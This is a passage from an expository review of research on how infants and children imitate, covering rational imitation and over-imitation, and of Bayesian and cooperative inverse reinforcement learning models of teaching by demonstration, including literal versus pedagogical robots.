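In a 1988 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, 14-month-old infants watched an adult lean forward and light up a box with their forehead. A week later, 8 of the 12 infants did the same, while no infant in the control groups did. Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) explain in *Beyond rational imitation* that this was puzzling because many experiments suggest that infants expect people to reach their goals efficiently, and a hand is better than a forehead for pressing a lamp. In their own study, about a third of the infants who used their heads failed to light the lamp, whereas using a hand always worked.

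Gergely, Bekkering and Király had proposed an answer in 2002. In their version of the experiment, the adult put on a blanket before lighting the lamp with her forehead. Some infants saw her leave it loose around her shoulders, with her hands free. Others saw her pretend to be cold and hold the blanket closed with both hands. A week later, 69 percent of the infants who had seen her hands free lit the lamp with their heads, compared with 21 percent of those who had seen them occupied.

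The researchers called this rational imitation. If the adult's hands are busy, that explains why she used her head, and an infant with free hands has no reason to do the same. If her hands are free and she uses her head anyway, the infant may conclude that using the head has some advantage.

All the infants in both groups also touched the lamp with their hands, so those who copied the adult hadn't overlooked the easier method.

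### Blankets, balls and conversation

In *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) suspected that the strange sight of an adult wrapped in a blanket drew infants' attention away from what she did with her head. They repeated the experiment and found the same difference: 10 of 14 infants copied her when her hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied.

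In a third group, the adult wrapped herself up at the start of a five-minute warm-up game and kicked the ball instead of using her hands. These infants had much longer to notice that her hands were busy, so according to the rational account few of them should have copied her. But they also had time to get used to the blanket, and 11 of 15 copied her. The reverse test, in which the adult's hands were free but she put two red smiley faces on the table, had a less clear result. In that test, 8 of 15 infants copied her, not significantly different from either of the original groups.

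*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) summarizes a different explanation from Paulus and colleagues, called motor resonance. On this theory, infants more readily copy an action that matches how they would perform it themselves. Infants who lean forward put their hands on the table to steady themselves. The adult with free hands did so too, but the adult holding the blanket didn't. To test the theory, Paulus and colleagues had the adult rest her hands on the table with a ball in each. Her hands were busy but her posture matched, and many infants copied her. When she held her empty hands in the air, few did. The rational account predicts the opposite in both cases.

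In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) defend the rational account against other experiments by the same group. In one, a large button held the blanket closed while the adult's hands hung free underneath. She could have used her hands, yet infants copied her less often than when her hands were visible. Buttelmann and Zmyj reply that infants may not understand buttons and couldn't see her hands, so they may have thought she was holding the blanket.

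In another experiment, the adult touched the lamp with her hand, which did nothing, and then lit it with her head. The copying rate was again low, even though the hand's failure seems an excellent reason to use the head. Buttelmann and Zmyj point out that the lamp was off when the infants received it, so any who tried it by hand may have decided it was broken. These objections are reasonable, but they don't explain the results with the balls or the raised hands. Motor resonance, in turn, doesn't easily explain the warm-up group, where most infants copied an adult whose hands were under a blanket.

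Heimann and colleagues expected to find the original difference in 63 children aged about 13 to 17 months, but did not find it. The adult in their study didn't shiver or say she was cold, so the children may have had less reason to think she needed to hold the blanket. However, Heimann and colleagues note that an earlier study found the difference in 12-month-olds without any spoken cues, when the adult's hands were tied to the table.

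The original researchers also changed their minds. Király and colleagues admit the rational account was hard to refute, because it treated both copying and not copying as signs of rationality. They suspected that copying depended on whether the adult was communicating with the infant. In their new experiment, the adult called some infants by name and made eye contact with them. For others, she came in without looking at them and performed the same actions at a table two meters away.

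This table shows how many infants used their heads in each experiment.

| Experiment | Hands free | Hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002 | 9 of 13 | 3 of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues, original version | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues, blanket on during warm-up | not tested | 11 of 15 |
| Heimann and colleagues, no sign of being cold | 12 of 26 | 17 of 37 |
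| Király and colleagues, adult addresses the infant | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Király and colleagues, adult ignores the infant | 5 of 17 | 8 of 18 |

When the adult ignored the infants, the difference disappeared, although they watched her for about as long. None of the three explanations predicts this on its own, because the blanket was just as strange, the posture was the same, and her hands were just as free. The adult who ignored the infants was also absent when they got the lamp, but a follow-up suggests her absence wasn't the reason. After a demonstration addressed to them, 9 of 13 infants used their heads with the adult present and 9 of 18 did without her, and the difference was not significant.

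Király and colleagues conclude that infants who are spoken to expect to learn something, and assume that using the head is part of how the lamp is supposed to work. Communication alone was not enough, though. When the adult stopped just short of the lamp and it stayed dark, only 1 of 14 infants copied her. Most of the infants who copied her in the main experiment did not reproduce her exact movement. Only three of the 28 began with the forehead, while the others used their mouth, nose or cheek, or just brought their head close. They seem to have learned the goal of touching the lamp with the head.

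The original difference is probably real. In the three experiments that followed the original script, 30 of 44 infants copied the adult when her hands were free, and 11 of 45 did when her hands were occupied. But the claim that infants reason about why she used her head is much less certain. The new explanation also does not easily explain the results from Beisert and colleagues' warm-up group, where the adult spoke to the infants and had an obvious reason not to use her hands, yet most of them still copied her. Most of the results fit a simpler explanation, that infants learn an odd action when an adult shows it to them and nothing distracts them.

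Researchers have also reported this kind of selective copying in dogs and in chimpanzees raised by people. Beisert and colleagues suspect that a simpler explanation can account for these findings too.

### The transparent box

Children don't always copy so selectively. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues' review of 54 studies, *‘Over-imitation’*, describes an experiment that Horner and Whiten published in 2005. An experimenter got a treat out of a puzzle box using a series of actions, some necessary and some useless. When the box was opaque, both young chimpanzees and children aged three and four tended to copy the whole series, which was sensible because they couldn't see what each action did. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the useless actions, but the children kept performing them.

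The chimpanzees were able to copy the useless actions, since they did so when the box was opaque. Once they could see how the box worked, they skipped those actions and did only what was needed to get the result, which Tomasello calls emulation. A few later studies of apes, including bonobos and orangutans, also found that the apes did not copy visibly useless actions.

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named the children's behavior over-imitation and tried hard to stop it. They first trained children aged three to five to spot unnecessary actions. For example, the experimenter tapped a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised children who said the feather was unnecessary. He then took a toy turtle out of a new, largely transparent object, again adding a useless step, told the child to get the turtle "however you want", and left the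 room.

Children who had watched the demonstrator performed the useless steps far more often than children who hadn't. Those who had done best in training copied just as much as the rest.

Lyons and colleagues then tried two more ways to discourage copying:

- They told the children that the experiment was over. The experimenter, apparently in a hurry, asked each child to check whether the turtles were back in their containers. Copying did not fall significantly for two of the three objects. It fell for the third, but children still performed the useless step about four times as often as those who had never seen it.
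- They warned a new group of 29 children that the experimenter might do something "silly and extra", and told them to do only what they had to. These children did not copy significantly less than those who had received no warning, though a group this small could have hidden a moderate effect.

Separating the object into two parts did reduce copying. The experimenter performed a useless action on one half and a useful one on the half containing the turtle. When a connector joined the halves, children often copied the useless action. Without the connector, they performed it no more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

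Even children who over-imitate don't copy every detail. One useless step was to turn a wire cage, which the experimenter sometimes did with an awkward handle. Of the children who copied the step after seeing the handle used, 78 percent found an easier way to turn the cage. Like the infants who touched the lamp with their noses, they copied what the adult did to the object but not exactly how.

### Visitors at Edinburgh Zoo

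Children in a laboratory may copy because they think the experimenter expects it. Hoehl and colleagues point out that a child who sees an adult carefully perform a pointless action may reasonably infer that the adult wants to do more than get the treat out of the box. In that case the child has understood the adult's intent, and the extra action is required by convention, like driving on the right in France.

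Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, removed this pressure by putting a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor slid out a bolt on top of the box, poked a stick through the hole and struck a false ceiling several times. None of this helped her reach the note inside. She then opened a door at the front, used the stick to fetch the note, laughed at it, put it back and walked away.

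Of the 100 visitors who saw this and then got the note out, 84 copied all or part of the useless sequence. Only 18 of the 121 visitors who hadn't seen it did any of the same things. Adults copied about as much as children. Of the 84 who removed the bolt, 78 also used the researcher's technique, pushing or dragging it. Afterwards, all the visitors said they hadn't known they were in an experiment.

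The comparison is flawed because visitors who started on the box before the researcher could demonstrate it went into the control group. They may have been more independent than the others, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 84 and 15 percent.

### Why copy a useless action?

Researchers have proposed four main explanations, which make different predictions about when people should stop copying.

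| Explanation | What the learner thinks | Copying should drop when... |
|---|---|---|
| mistaken causal belief | this step helps to open the box | the step clearly can't affect the box |
| copying now to understand later | this step may help, and I can drop it later | the learner gains experience |
| norm learning | this is how one is supposed to do it | nothing suggests a rule or custom |
| affiliation | I want to be like this person, or to share the activity | the person is absent or unpleasant |

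Lyons and colleagues favor mistaken causal belief as the explanation for over-imitation. They argue that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on a new object as necessary, and can't stop themselves even when warned. The object in two halves supports this, since an action on one half could hardly affect the other without touching it. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* also supports this view, linking over-imitation to whether the tool also does something useful and whether the child has already failed at the task.

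But children also copy actions they know are pointless. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with simple, familiar objects. In one task, a woman unclipped a clear box, tapped the lid twice and took out a toy duck. The experimenter told the children to get the duck as quickly as they could, and later asked them how sensible or silly each action was. Children often copied the useless actions, and were more likely to copy those they rated silly than those they rated sensible. Copying also increased with age, though older children should understand boxes better. These children were mostly older than those in Lyons and colleagues' study and already knew how such objects work, so younger children might still have false beliefs about unfamiliar objects.

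Learners who copy now to understand later don't need to believe that every step is necessary. Tapping a box takes a second, while leaving out a necessary step could mean losing the treat. Copying is then an easy precaution, as it was for the robot that avoided the loose tile without knowing about it. This explanation fits the zoo visitors well, and Whiten and colleagues prefer it. It predicts that people will drop useless steps as they gain experience, but they do so slowly. In *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information*, children and adults performed 46 percent of the unnecessary actions on their first attempt at a puzzle box and 38 percent on their third. The precaution also makes little sense for the children who tapped a familiar box and called it silly.

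Norm learning could explain why those children copied, since people follow many customs that they know have no practical effect. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that a child who sees an action as a norm should think that everyone ought to perform it. Preschoolers do protest when a puppet leaves out the useless steps, even if the puppet gets the reward. In another experiment, children making a necklace copied a pointless step, touching each bead to the forehead, only when they heard something like "everyone here always does this". But the zoo visitors saw one stranger use the box once, which is weak evidence of a custom. Norm learning also doesn't explain why separating the two halves of an object stops children from copying, because a custom needn't have any physical effect.

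There is also some evidence that children copy to affiliate with the demonstrator. Király and colleagues describe a study in which one adult showed four-year-olds useless actions and another showed them an efficient method. The children performed the useless actions less often when the efficient adult handed them the object than when the other adult did. Marsh and colleagues found that older children copied more from a live person than from a video. However, the children in Lyons and colleagues' study copied when alone, and the zoo visitors copied a stranger who had already walked away.

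*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) tested whether five-year-olds would copy someone they had reason to dislike. During a drawing session, one adult tore up another's picture and a third adult comforted the victim. Either the mean adult or the kind one then took a marble from a transparent box after four useless actions: clapping, pushing a lever, tapping a stick against her palm and pressing a button. Later, the other of these two adults showed the child how to get a marble without these actions.

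| Useless actions performed, of 4 | Mean adult showed them | Kind adult showed them |
|---|---|---|
| after the inefficient demonstration | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| after the other adult's efficient one | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Children who had seen no demonstration performed 0.6 of the actions on average, mostly because half of them pushed the lever. So children did copy the mean adult, which a simple affiliation account wouldn't predict. They copied the kind adult slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

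Schleihauf and Hoehl argue for a two-process account in which children first copy actions on an object without much thought, and consider whom they want to resemble only once they know there is an easier way. The large drop after the efficient demonstration fits the first part. The second part predicts that children will keep copying the kind adult more than the mean one. Comparing each group with children who had seen no demonstration gave weak evidence for this, but the direct test of whether the two groups changed differently was not significant.

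Hoehl and colleagues conclude that several motives contribute to children's copying, and that their importance depends on the task, the action and the person demonstrating. An observer therefore can't tell from a copied action alone what the child believes about it. A child who taps the box may think that tapping opens it, that it might help, that it is the proper way, or that it would be friendly to join in. Children with these different beliefs would behave differently from one another if the box were in two halves, if they had used it many times, or if a puppet skipped the tap.

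### When the adult seems to be teaching

In Király and colleagues' study, infants copied the adult's odd method mainly when she spoke to them. Similarly, Buchsbaum and colleagues found in 2011 that children copied a full sequence of actions more often from an adult who claimed to be teaching them than from one who claimed not to know how the toy worked. This is reasonable, because a knowledgeable teacher would probably leave out a step that did nothing, while someone trying things out would include many such steps.

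The review *The development of social learning* lists several other studies in which infants and young children copied more after an adult called their name, made eye contact or addressed the demonstration to them. But the effect is not universal. The older children in Marsh and colleagues' study copied useless actions more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact, and the researcher at the zoo addressed nobody.

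Wang and Meltzoff (2020), in *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children*, tested 210 four-year-olds in Xuzhou, China. A woman performed three unnecessary actions on each of several new objects, such as stroking a doorbell with a makeup brush before ringing it. With some children she smiled, made eye contact and spoke warmly, and with others she kept her eyes on the object and spoke in a neutral voice. Whether the children had already played with the objects significantly affected how faithfully they copied her, but her manner did not.

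Wang and Meltzoff had expected this because, they say, Chinese parents rely less on such friendly cues when they teach. The study had no comparison group from another country, so it can't show that culture was the reason. The children in the neutral condition also sat across from an adult at school who told them they would get a turn next, so they may have assumed she was teaching them anyway.

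## Demonstrations made to teach

The cook who used the left burner for three omelettes was only making breakfast. If the same cook were training an apprentice, they might switch burners every time so that the apprentice doesn't think the burner is part of the recipe. Making breakfast while someone happens to watch is a literal demonstration, meaning behavior aimed only at doing the task. Switching burners to teach the apprentice is a pedagogical demonstration, meaning behavior chosen so that the learner will infer the right rule or goal.

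*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with even numbers. A teacher could give the examples 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. Someone drawing at random, with replacement, from the even numbers up to 1,000 would be equally likely to get either sequence. But 2, 2, 2 also fits the rule "only the number 2", which 2, 18, 202 rules out. Under that rule, 2, 2, 2 would be certain, so by the size principle it favors "only the number 2" over "even numbers" by 500 × 500 × 500, or 125 million, to one.

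Even 2, 18, 202 isn't a perfect choice, because all three numbers end in 2 or 8. A teacher who thought the pupil might notice this would replace one with 64. The best examples therefore depend on what else the learner might believe.

### Reasoning about each other

A learner who knows that someone is teaching can also learn from the choice of examples. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two formulas, for a hypothesis $h$ and an example or set of examples $d$:

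$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \;\propto\; P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \;\propto\; P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The teacher favors examples that would make the learner believe the right hypothesis. The learner applies Bayes' rule, using the teacher's probability of choosing those examples as the likelihood. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favors the best examples. When $\alpha$ is 0, the teacher picks at random among all the examples that fit the hypothesis, and when it is very high, the teacher always picks the best. Shafto and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

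Each formula depends on the other, so the calculation needs a starting point, such as a learner who thinks the examples are random. The following example has the same structure as one that Shafto and colleagues work through. A gardener has three flower beds in a row and wants a helper to water one bed, two adjacent beds or all three. The helper finds these six possible rules equally plausible. The gardener demonstrates on two of the beds, watering a bed if it needs water and walking past it if it doesn't.

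Suppose the gardener waters the left bed and walks past the right one. The rule must be "left only" or "left and middle".

1. A helper who thinks the gardener picked two beds at random gives each rule a probability of 50 percent.
2. The gardener considers every demonstration that fits the rule, works out how strongly this helper would then believe the rule, and chooses among the demonstrations in proportion.
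3. A helper who knows that the gardener chooses this way updates on those probabilities.

| Rule | Demonstration that fits | Helper's belief in the rule (step 1) | Chance the gardener chooses it (step 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| left only | water left, pass middle | 100% | 40% |
| left only | pass middle, pass right | 100% | 40% |
| left only | **water left, pass right** | 50% | 20% |
| left and middle | water left, water middle | 50% | 33% |
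| left and middle | water middle, pass right | 50% | 33% |
| left and middle | **water left, pass right** | 50% | 33% |

If the rule were "left only", the gardener could have shown that by walking past the middle bed. In step 3, the probability of "left and middle" is therefore 33 / (33 + 20), or about 63 percent. The helper should water the middle bed, although the gardener's demonstration didn't include it.

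The gardener can then take this smarter helper into account, and so on. Further rounds raise the figure to 69 and then 74 percent, and it keeps rising toward 100. Shafto and colleagues use the end point of this process as their prediction, but they don't claim that people go through the rounds in their heads.

### Corners and extremes

In one experiment, 18 students saw a rectangle on a screen and marked two points to help someone else guess where it was. The computer labeled each point as inside or outside. The model predicts that teachers will mark opposite corners or points just outside the edge. After adjusting for area, 87 percent of the inside points were in the corners and 97 percent of the outside points were near the edge. A learner who gets random points needs six particular ones to be certain of the rectangle, but two well-chosen points are enough for a good guess.

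Other students had to guess a rectangle from points labeled as inside or outside it. When they believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points, they drew rectangles with those points near the corners, but students who picked their own points didn't. With one point inside and one outside, only students who had played the teacher drew rectangles with the inside point near a corner. Shafto and colleagues suggest that these students remembered what they had done as teachers, which is easier than working out a teacher's reasoning from scratch.

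Another experiment kept the examples the same and changed only what learners believed about them. A category called "widgets" consisted of 27 lines of different lengths, mostly close to the average. The researchers asked 28 students to choose three lines to teach someone the range, and nearly half picked one short, one medium and one long line. The researchers then showed 84 other people either teachers' choices or random draws, and told them either that a teacher had chosen the lines or that they were random. People generalized to a narrower range of lengths when they believed a teacher had chosen the lines, whether or not this was true. This is reasonable, because a teacher would have included the extremes.

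Children choose informative examples too. Shafto and colleagues describe a study by Rhodes and colleagues in which children who had to teach a fact about dogs preferred to use a golden retriever, a Dalmatian and a collie rather than three Dalmatians.

### Showing which way you are going

Actions can work like chosen examples. Ho and colleagues combined the teaching model with inverse reinforcement learning. They start with a noisily rational person who is only doing the task, then add an observer who infers the goal from that person's path, and finally a demonstrator who picks a path with the observer in mind. For a path $j$ and a reward function $R$, the last step is

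$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \;\propto\; P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

One of two equally efficient routes can reveal a person's goal much earlier than the other. Consider a grid with a start in the lower left corner and possible goals in the upper right and lower right corners. Going up first and going right first are equally quick ways to reach the upper right. Suppose a person with that goal starts in each direction half the time, while a person heading for the lower right starts upward only 10 percent of the time. An observer who initially considers both goals equally likely will give the upper goal a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 83 percent after a step up, but only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) = 36 percent after a step to the right.

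Ho and colleagues tested this with three goals and analyzed data from 59 people. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, while others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For the two goals where the model predicted a difference, people showing the task to a partner took the more revealing path an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for people only doing the task.

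People who were showing also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model did not predict. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to signal that they were now heading directly for it.

Roboticists call movement that reveals its goal early "legible". Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished it in 2013 from predictable movement, which is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right-hand cup of two that stand side by side. If it reaches efficiently, it moves almost straight ahead, and a person watching can't tell which cup it is reaching for until late. If it swings out to the right, it takes longer but makes its goal clear sooner. A person who already knew the goal might find the detour odd.

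An observer can tell from legible movement what the robot is doing now, which is enough for someone who wants to take the other cup. A learner also needs to know what to do in new situations.

### Walking in circles on safe tiles

Ho and colleagues therefore designed their second experiment so that the lesson, which tile colors were safe, would apply to other grids. Players moved across colored tiles to a yellow goal. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose the player two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. The researchers told every player which colors were safe. Half of the 58 people whose data they analyzed just played, and the other half knew that someone would watch their moves and then play on a different grid.

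If orange and cyan are safe, the quickest route may cross only orange tiles, so an observer learns nothing about cyan. People showing which colors were safe made detours over several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth where two safe colors met. They revisited places an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for people who were just playing.

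Both groups earned about the same number of points because extra steps on safe tiles didn't reduce their scores, so the experiment couldn't show how much people would give up to teach.

Ho and colleagues also fed the recorded paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. Overall, it recovered the true rewards more accurately from people who were showing the task than from people who were only doing it. The paper plots the improvement but gives no number for it. The researchers had constrained the algorithm so that no colored tile could be worth more than zero. Without that limit, it might have assigned a positive reward to orange tiles because people circled on them.

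### Knowing that it is a lesson

The algorithm benefited from better demonstrations even though it had no information that they were meant to teach. To test whether having this information helps people, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, showed all 464 recorded paths to new participants, who judged which colors were safe. The researchers told some participants that the player "knows that you are watching and is trying to show you" the safe and dangerous colors.

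Watching someone who was demonstrating in order to teach multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by 1.5, while being told that the demonstration was a lesson multiplied them by 1.14. An observer who would otherwise be right 75 percent of the time would be right about 82 percent of the time in the first case and 77 percent in the second, so most of the benefit came from what the demonstrator did. But confidence rose by about the same amount in both cases, 3.3 and 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. Being told it was a lesson therefore made people more confident without making them much more accurate.

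The 2018 paper also improved the model of the demonstrator, who now cares about both the task and the observer. The reward for each step is

$$R_{\text{show}} = R_{\text{task}} + \kappa\,(b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}})$$

where $b$ is the observer's belief in the right answer and $\kappa$ is how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. A large $\kappa$ can make a costly detour worthwhile.

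*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a game in which teaching could mean losing points. Players lost one point for each step and ten for each red tile they landed on. Green "jumper" tiles carried the player over the next tile 75 percent of the time if they were strong and 25 percent if they were weak. Trying to jump over a red tile therefore lost the player an average of 2.5 points in penalties with strong jumpers and 7.5 with weak ones. If the way around takes five extra steps, only a player who knows that the jumpers are strong should try the jump.

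An observer who understands this can learn from the attempt even if the player lands on the red tile. Among the 80 participants, those demonstrating jumped more often than those just playing, and a larger share of their jumps were risky. If demonstrators thought observers learned only from how the tiles behaved, they would have no reason to take extra risks, since safe jumps would show that equally well. So people seem to expect observers to think about why a demonstrator acted.

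Observers' odds of identifying the jumpers were 2.31 times as high after watching someone who was showing. This time, telling observers that it was a lesson made no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that with only two possible answers and much clearer demonstrations, the observers had little left to infer. Across the two games, people gave lessons clear enough that even a literal reading of their actions works well, so observers can learn from them without recognizing them as lessons.

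### Natural pedagogy

Infants may start with stronger expectations about teaching. According to Csibra and Gergely's 2009 theory of natural pedagogy, when an adult makes eye contact with a child or calls their name, the child expects to learn something that applies generally, not just to the object in front of them. Shafto and colleagues point out that this is a claim about the learner's prior, whereas their own model is about the likelihood. A child could expect adults both to teach general facts and to choose helpful examples.

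If an adult repeatedly hides a toy under one container and then, in full view, hides it under another, ten-month-olds often still search under the original one. Topál and colleagues found in 2008 that infants made this well-known mistake significantly less often when the adult didn't address them. This is evidence for the theory, according to which infants whom the adult addressed had learned that toys belong under the original container.

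In a 2012 study that Ho and colleagues describe, Butler and Markman found a similar effect in four-year-olds. An experimenter put a block called a "blicket" on some paperclips, which stuck to it, and then gave the children blickets that weren't magnetic. Children tried harder to pick up paperclips with these if the experimenter had said "Look, watch this" before using the first block than if the experimenter had silently placed it on the paperclips or dropped it by accident. Those who heard this seem to have learned that blickets in general are magnetic. Three-year-olds did not show this pattern.

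Critics object that eye contact and a child's name also attract attention. An infant who pays more attention to the original container may simply form a stronger habit of searching there. Attention explains the lamp experiment by Király and colleagues less convincingly, because the infants whom the adult ignored watched for about as long as the others. But the four-year-olds in Xuzhou copied without these cues.

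It is also unclear whether children need a special expectation. Ho and colleagues point out that adults have a lot of general knowledge that children lack, so a child who thinks an adult is trying to tell them something can reasonably guess that it will be useful elsewhere. Their model reproduces the main pattern in Butler and Markman's results and in the lamp experiment by assuming that children reason about why the adult chose to show them something. They built these versions of the model after the results were known, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction.

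### Machines as pupils and teachers

A program that treats a person's examples as a random sample ignores the information in how the person chose them. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied people teaching regular expressions, which are formulas for patterns in text, by giving strings that did or didn't match. The helpful examples came in clusters, so a string's neighbors in the list also carried information. The paper gave a proof of concept for adding reasoning about teaching to an existing learning algorithm.

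*Beyond Skepticism* (2026) proposes testing whether a language model can tell deliberate teaching from accidental exposure. In a translation exercise, another player either deliberately corrects the model or accidentally reveals their own translation. The model should give a correction more weight when the other player wants it to succeed. To vary this, the exercise has the players either cooperate or compete.

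*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, as teachers. Each model was given a map of numbered circles and the path a learner had taken through it to collect points. The learner knew only some of the links between circles and had chosen the best route those links allowed. The model could reveal one link to the learner.

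In an example from the instructions, the learner visits circles worth 2, 1 and 1 points, not knowing that a link from the second circle leads to one worth 3. If the teacher reveals that link, the learner will take it and raise their total from 4 to 6. A teacher who doesn't think about the learner might always reveal the link between the circles with the most points, even though the learner may already know that link.

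Most models' choices best matched those of a teacher who infers what the learner doesn't know. People were more divided. Some reasoned this way, while others relied on shortcuts. Harootonian and colleagues caution that a model could have learned a rule that gives the same answers without representing the learner's knowledge. Revealing a link is also easier than designing a demonstration, because the learner sees exactly what the teacher means.

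The researchers next had the models practice by marking three links the learner probably didn't know, then choosing one to reveal. An earlier study found that this exercise made people better teachers, even after they stopped doing it. The models marked sensible links, but their later teaching did not reliably improve.

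## When the learner misjudges the teacher's purpose

The gardener's helper concluded from the choice of beds that the rule probably included the middle one. This reasoning works only if the gardener was teaching. If the gardener happened to pass those two beds on the way to the shed, the choice of beds gives the helper no evidence about the middle one. A learner can also make the opposite mistake and treat a carefully chosen lesson as ordinary behavior.

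### Pavement or grass

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse for a robot. They use "literal" and "pedagogical" to describe both the robot and the person. A literal robot assumes that the person is just doing the task, and a pedagogical robot assumes that the person is teaching.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal walker uses it half the time, while a pedagogical walker always uses it to show that it is allowed. If the grass isn't allowed, both stay on the pavement.

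Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement.

| | Chance of pavement if grass is allowed | Chance of pavement if it isn't | Belief that grass is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| literal robot | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| pedagogical robot | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The literal robot is less certain than it could be if the walker is teaching. The pedagogical robot is too certain if the walker is literal, because it rules out a possibility that has a one in three chance of being true.

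To see what these errors might cost, imagine that the robot makes deliveries. Crossing the grass saves six minutes if it is allowed, and does as much harm as a 20-minute delay if it isn't. The robot can also ask the owner, which takes one minute. After seeing someone on the pavement, the pedagogical robot goes around. The literal robot asks, because a one in three chance of saving six minutes is worth two minutes on average. If grass is allowed half the time, the average savings are:

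| | Literal robot | Pedagogical robot |
|---|---|---|
| pedagogical walker | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| literal walker | 2.25 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

### A game with a shared goal

Milli and Dragan's analysis builds on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game between a human and a robot defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is.

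The game differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the robot aims to get the person coffee, whereas a robot that adopted the goals it inferred from watching the person's morning routine would try to get coffee for itself. Second, ordinary methods assume that the person does the task efficiently, but making a cup of coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone to make it. In the game, the person has a reason to stop and show the robot where the spare coffee is, because both players gain if the robot learns.

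Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose that a paperclip is worth 0.49 points to the person and a staple 0.51, and that the robot assumes the person is literal.

| The person makes | Points now | The robot then makes | Points later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
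| two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| one of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

A literal person would make two staples. But by choosing differently and giving up 0.02 points, the person can show the robot that the two products are worth about the same, and gain more than four points later. The person has a reason to teach because the robot assumes that people are literal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach.

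Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) solved larger versions of the game in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their solutions, the human teaches, the robot interprets the behavior as teaching, and the human gets more of what they want. But an optimal pair of strategies works only if both players follow it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a person clearly can't feasibly be programmed to do so.

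*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that computing such a pair is also still too slow to do while the robot is helping someone. A simpler approach is to fix a model of the person and find the robot's best response to it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines a best response this way for a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Designers who take this approach have to decide whether the person in the model is teaching.

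### Ranking the four pairings

In the delivery example, the robot saves the most time when both sides are pedagogical, followed by a pedagogical walker with a literal robot, then two literal players, and finally a literal walker with a pedagogical robot. Milli and Dragan prove that this order holds, allowing for ties, in any game in which the human and the robot share a payoff. Let $V$ be the payoff, with one letter for the human followed by one for the robot (P for pedagogical, L for literal):

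$$V_{PP} \ge V_{PL} \ge V_{LL} \ge V_{LP}$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. The pedagogical robot is the best response to a pedagogical human, so the literal robot can't do better with one.
2. With the literal robot, a pedagogical human does at least as well as a literal one, because that is what the teaching is for.
3. The literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so the pedagogical robot can't do better with one.

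Lines 1 and 3 assume that each robot responds perfectly to the kind of person it expects, which requires an accurate model of that person. Line 2 assumes much less, because the human can be irrational in any way, as long as trying to teach the literal robot doesn't make things worse than just doing the task.

The literal robot's worst case is therefore at least as good as the pedagogical robot's, but the pedagogical robot can still do better on average if enough people teach. In the delivery example, expecting a lesson saves half a minute when the walker is teaching and loses three quarters of a minute when the walker isn't, so the pedagogical robot is better if more than 60 percent of walkers teach. If asking the owner took 1.9 minutes instead of one, the saving would be 0.95 minutes and the loss only 0.075, and the pedagogical robot would be better even if only 8 percent of walkers taught.

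### Tests with real teachers

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected in their colored-tile game from people who were just playing and people who were teaching. The robots used models of players that Ho and colleagues had already fitted to human behavior.

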